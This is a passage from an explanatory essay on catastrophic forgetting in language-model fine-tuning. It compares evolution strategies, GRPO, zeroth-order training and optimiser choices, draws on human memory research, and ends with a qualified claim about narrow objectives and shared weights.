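This result comes from one model and one old task, and measuring from the best checkpoint exaggerates the loss. But much of the forgetting came when the model was learning almost nothing new, so that forgetting can't have been necessary for learning.

Hoy, Wang and Pan ran a broader comparison in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (April 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in turn: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and yes/no questions about short passages. Each task had 200 training prompts, and GRPO had no KL penalty. The table shows accuracy on two tests not used in training, MMLU (general knowledge) and IFEval (instruction following).

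| | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.5% | 79.7% |
| After evolution strategies | 73.8% | 81.9% |
| After GRPO | 78.3% | 78.4% |

On MMLU, evolution strategies lost 3.7 points and GRPO gained 0.8. The order reversed on IFEval, where evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. IFEval has only about 540 prompts, so those changes amount to a dozen answers or fewer. The MMLU drop for evolution strategies is more reliable because it occurred after all four tasks.

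With 300 steps per task, evolution strategies badly damaged performance on tasks the model had learned earlier in the sequence. Hoy and colleagues describe the method as comparatively stable with 100 steps, the setting they used for the scores in the table. Averaged over three repeat runs, however, accuracy on Countdown fell from 74.5% just after training to 64.9% at the end of the sequence, with wide variation between runs. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under evolution strategies but rose slightly under GRPO.

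### A random walk through the weights

Hoy and colleagues explain the large weight changes as a random walk. Most changes to a model's billions of weights have almost no effect on the reward for a particular task. Gradient descent doesn't move in those directions because the gradient there is zero. In the two-weight example, it left the second weight at exactly 1. Evolution strategies adds a little leftover noise in every direction at every step, and nothing pulls the weights back. After T steps in a model with d weights, the expected distance is about

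α × √(T × d / N)

With their settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30 and about 4 billion weights), this gives a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, and the measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO moved the weights only 1.0 and 1.8 over the same tasks. *Hyper-ES* (2026) derives the same kind of drift and adds that, in so many dimensions, a random change is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the useful direction.

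A direction that has no effect on Countdown scores can still affect general knowledge, so the drift can eventually damage old abilities. Hoy and colleagues tested this by moving the weights different distances along each method's overall direction of change. On the two outside tests, the evolution-strategies direction did about as much damage as a random one, and the GRPO direction did more than either over the same distance. GRPO therefore seems to forget less because it moves the weights a much shorter distance, not because gradients point in safer directions.

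However, the distance the weights move doesn't by itself determine how much a model forgets. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three models on GSM8K's maths problems and tested them on five other benchmarks. Evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. The table gives the average change across the five benchmarks, in percentage points, for a single attempt at each question and for the best of 32.

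| Model | One attempt, evolution strategies | One attempt, GRPO | 32 attempts, evolution strategies | 32 attempts, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.5 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Neither method caused much forgetting here. Ba and colleagues also found that they could undo most of the weight changes, starting with the smallest, and keep most of the gain in mathematics. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the smallest 93% of the changes accounted for little of what the model had learned.

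Ba and colleagues suggest that the model in Abdi and colleagues' study had overfitted its small training set. That explanation doesn't fit well, because Countdown accuracy in that study stayed near its peak while HellaSwag accuracy fell. Hoy and colleagues also measured a loss on MMLU with equally small training sets, but saw no overfitting. It may matter more that Ba and colleagues trained on one task at a time and used different benchmarks. They accept that the method might preserve abilities less reliably over repeated updates.

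Other gradient-free methods can forget less than gradient descent. Zeroth-order training measures the loss with a small random change added to the weights and again with it subtracted, and the difference sets how far to move along that direction. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* used it with LoRA to train T5, an older language model, on sequences of text-classification tasks. On one sequence, forgetting was 7.4 points, compared with 37.0 under gradient descent, but the paper's learning score also fell, from 73.2 to 57.5. On a longer sequence, forgetting fell from 50.6 points to 15.8 with about the same learning score, although that score varied widely between runs.

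The paper's theory compares steps of equal length. If the method tries q random directions in a model with d weights, the expected damage to an old task at its minimum is proportional to

(1 − τ) × curvature along the new-task gradient + τ × average curvature, where τ = d / (q + d + 1)

With one direction and a million weights, τ is almost exactly 1, so only the average curvature matters. For steps of equal length, zeroth-order training then does less damage than gradient descent if the new-task gradient points in a direction of above-average curvature, and more if it doesn't. Hoy and colleagues' finding about the GRPO direction suggests that above-average curvature may be common. But the average zeroth-order step here makes only about 0.1% as much progress along the gradient as a gradient-descent step of the same length, so a gradient-free method has to move the weights much further to learn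 as much.

These experiments show that gradient descent is not the only cause of forgetting. However, evolution strategies is "gradient-free" only in the sense that it doesn't run backpropagation. On average, it moves along the gradient of a smoothed version of the reward. It still optimises a narrow objective and changes weights that every task shares, so three of the four premises apply to it unchanged. The claim can be defended on these grounds, but it then becomes a claim about narrow objectives and shared weights, with gradient descent as the most common case.

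### Gradient descent that forgets little

The claim can also look too broad, because gradient descent causes hardly any forgetting when the data is mixed, when the steps are well chosen, and often when a model trains on its own answers.

Mixing old data into fine-tuning puts the old tasks back into the loss, so its success is consistent with the argument. If the argument is right, mixing should reduce forgetting, and it does, though not always by much. In Bethune and colleagues' experiments, a 1% share of old text prevented most of the forgetting. In Han and colleagues' Korean experiments, the same share prevented 28% of it in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 38% in OLMo-2-1B. Most of each gradient still came from the new task, because 99% of the text was Korean.

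Changing the step size is a more serious challenge, because the loss still covers only the new task. FINCH, for example, sets the learning rate from the new-task loss alone, yet it protected Qwen3-4B's old abilities while performing almost as well on the new task. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* reports a similar result with RISE, which computes the exact gradient by backpropagation and then randomises its direction within each block of weights. On the T5 sequence where ordinary training lost 37.0 points to forgetting, RISE lost 6.6 with the same learning score. Randomising the direction also reduces the average movement along the gradient, so part of the benefit may come from smaller effective steps.

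A narrow loss therefore doesn't have to produce catastrophic forgetting. The best objection is that none of these methods is guaranteed to prevent it. Reinforcement learning caused large drops in performance on some image tasks, and Joshi and colleagues' best settings for the bar exam still damaged old abilities. The researchers also had to test the model on the old tasks to find those settings, so their choices relied on information about those tasks that the loss didn't contain.

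### How much is the optimiser's fault?

Some forgetting is a bug, in the sense that developers can remove it without losing any of the new learning. The clearest case comes from Han and colleagues, who removed much of the forgetting on Korean by raising Adam's ε for the output vectors. Freezing the vectors of rare tokens also removed much of it.

Han and colleagues got almost the same result a third way, by updating a token's vector only when the token appeared in the current batch. This agreement makes it more likely that they had found the cause and not a lucky setting. The benefit also grew with longer training. When they trained Pythia-12B on 160 million tokens of Korean instead of 40 million, forgetting without the change rose from 0.044 to 0.076 nats, and the share that the change removed rose from 76% to 84%.

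Forgetting also depends on the choice of optimiser. Muon is a newer optimiser that rescales the update to each weight matrix so that all its directions have roughly equal strength. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) fine-tuned small models on code, mathematics, music and other text, and compared optimisers at the same fine-tuning loss. Muon and its variants caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, in one model and 2.1 times as much in another. AdamW had an advantage because the models had been pretrained with it, and switching optimisers is known to damage existing knowledge. Even so, because the fine-tuning loss was the same, learning the new data did not require the extra forgetting.

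Optimiser settings can't account for all forgetting. Raising ε for the output vectors did little to reduce forgetting when the new data were English instructions, so Han and colleagues also tried raising it for the inner layers. This removed several times as much forgetting in both models they tested, but in one it also reduced learning, probably because the inner weights support both old and new abilities. Erasing Adam's stored gradients may also have reduced forgetting partly by slowing learning.

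Adam's ε and stored gradients can make forgetting worse, but plain gradient descent has neither and can still cause it. The usual value of ε is a reasonable default for general training, though it works badly for narrow fine-tuning.

### How people avoid it

People learn new things all the time without losing most of what they know. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* gives the example of someone who learns to sort fruit by size, then by colour, and can still sort by size afterwards. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned a list of word pairs and then a second list that paired the same first words with different partners. They still remembered about half of the first list. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a similar task, it retained almost none of the first list.

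An influential explanation comes from *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995), which argues that the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus and nearby structures store new experiences quickly, while the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, learns slowly. The hippocampus repeatedly reactivates recent memories in the neocortex, mixed in with other experiences, and each repetition changes the connections there only a little.

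The evidence comes partly from brain damage. A patient known as HM, who had large parts of the hippocampal system removed, could no longer form most kinds of new memory. He also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, while much older ones seemed intact. In two experiments, rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience behaved as if it had never happened, but rats damaged later remembered it much better. If a memory survives only when the damage comes late, it must have changed form or moved elsewhere in the meantime.

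McClelland and colleagues used neural networks to explain why the brain would be built this way. Networks that learn by changing shared connections can discover the general structure of a subject only if they learn gradually and see new items interleaved with old ones. *A complementary systems account of word learning* describes this requirement as a trade-off for robust performance and generalisation in networks trained by gradient descent. On this theory, the brain uses two of the remedies that work for language models, small steps and replay. Not all researchers accept the theory, and how the brain learns continually is still an open question.

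The brain doesn't avoid interference completely, either. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) taught people and networks two rule-based tasks in sequence, then retested them on the first. When the tasks were similar, both people and networks learned the second faster but made more errors on the first afterwards. The people who gained more from the similarity, called "lumpers", also suffered more interference.

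*The effects of task similarity during representation learning* found interference in people's brains and in a network when two tasks were similar but not identical. The network showed no interference when the tasks were unrelated, and it learned faster when they had the same structure. Evron and colleagues' linear models behave similarly, with the most forgetting at intermediate angles between tasks.

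These results suggest that forgetting is not specific to gradient descent. McClelland and colleagues' reasoning applies to any system that learns by changing shared connections, whether or not it computes a gradient. It also suggests that forgetting is avoidable in practice, as long as the system keeps revisiting the old material.

### The claim that survives

No training method can guarantee to preserve an old task that it has no information about, as the two-weight model shows. The model starts with weights (1, 1), and the new example, input (1, 0) with right answer 3, requires the first weight to become 3. Suppose one developer wants to keep the model's answer of 2 to the input (1, 1), which requires the second weight to become −1. Another wants to keep its answer of 1 to the input (0, 1), which requires the second weight to stay at 1. A method that uses only the starting model and the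 new data will treat both cases alike, because these are the same for both developers, so it must fail at least one of them. This applies to evolution strategies as well as gradient descent.

Real language models have far more room to fit old and new tasks together, which is why good settings can work so well. But many sets of weights still fit the new data about equally well while differing greatly on old tasks, and the new-task loss does not favor those that keep French over those that lose it. Replay, penalties and tests on old tasks all help by specifying what the model should keep.

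The strongest defensible version of the claim is therefore that gradient descent does not reliably protect an old task that is absent from the loss and shares weights with the new one. The same is true of any other method that optimises the same loss. How much the model forgets depends on the data, the step size, the source of the training answers and the optimiser, and developers can often reduce forgetting a great deal without giving up what the model learned from the new task.
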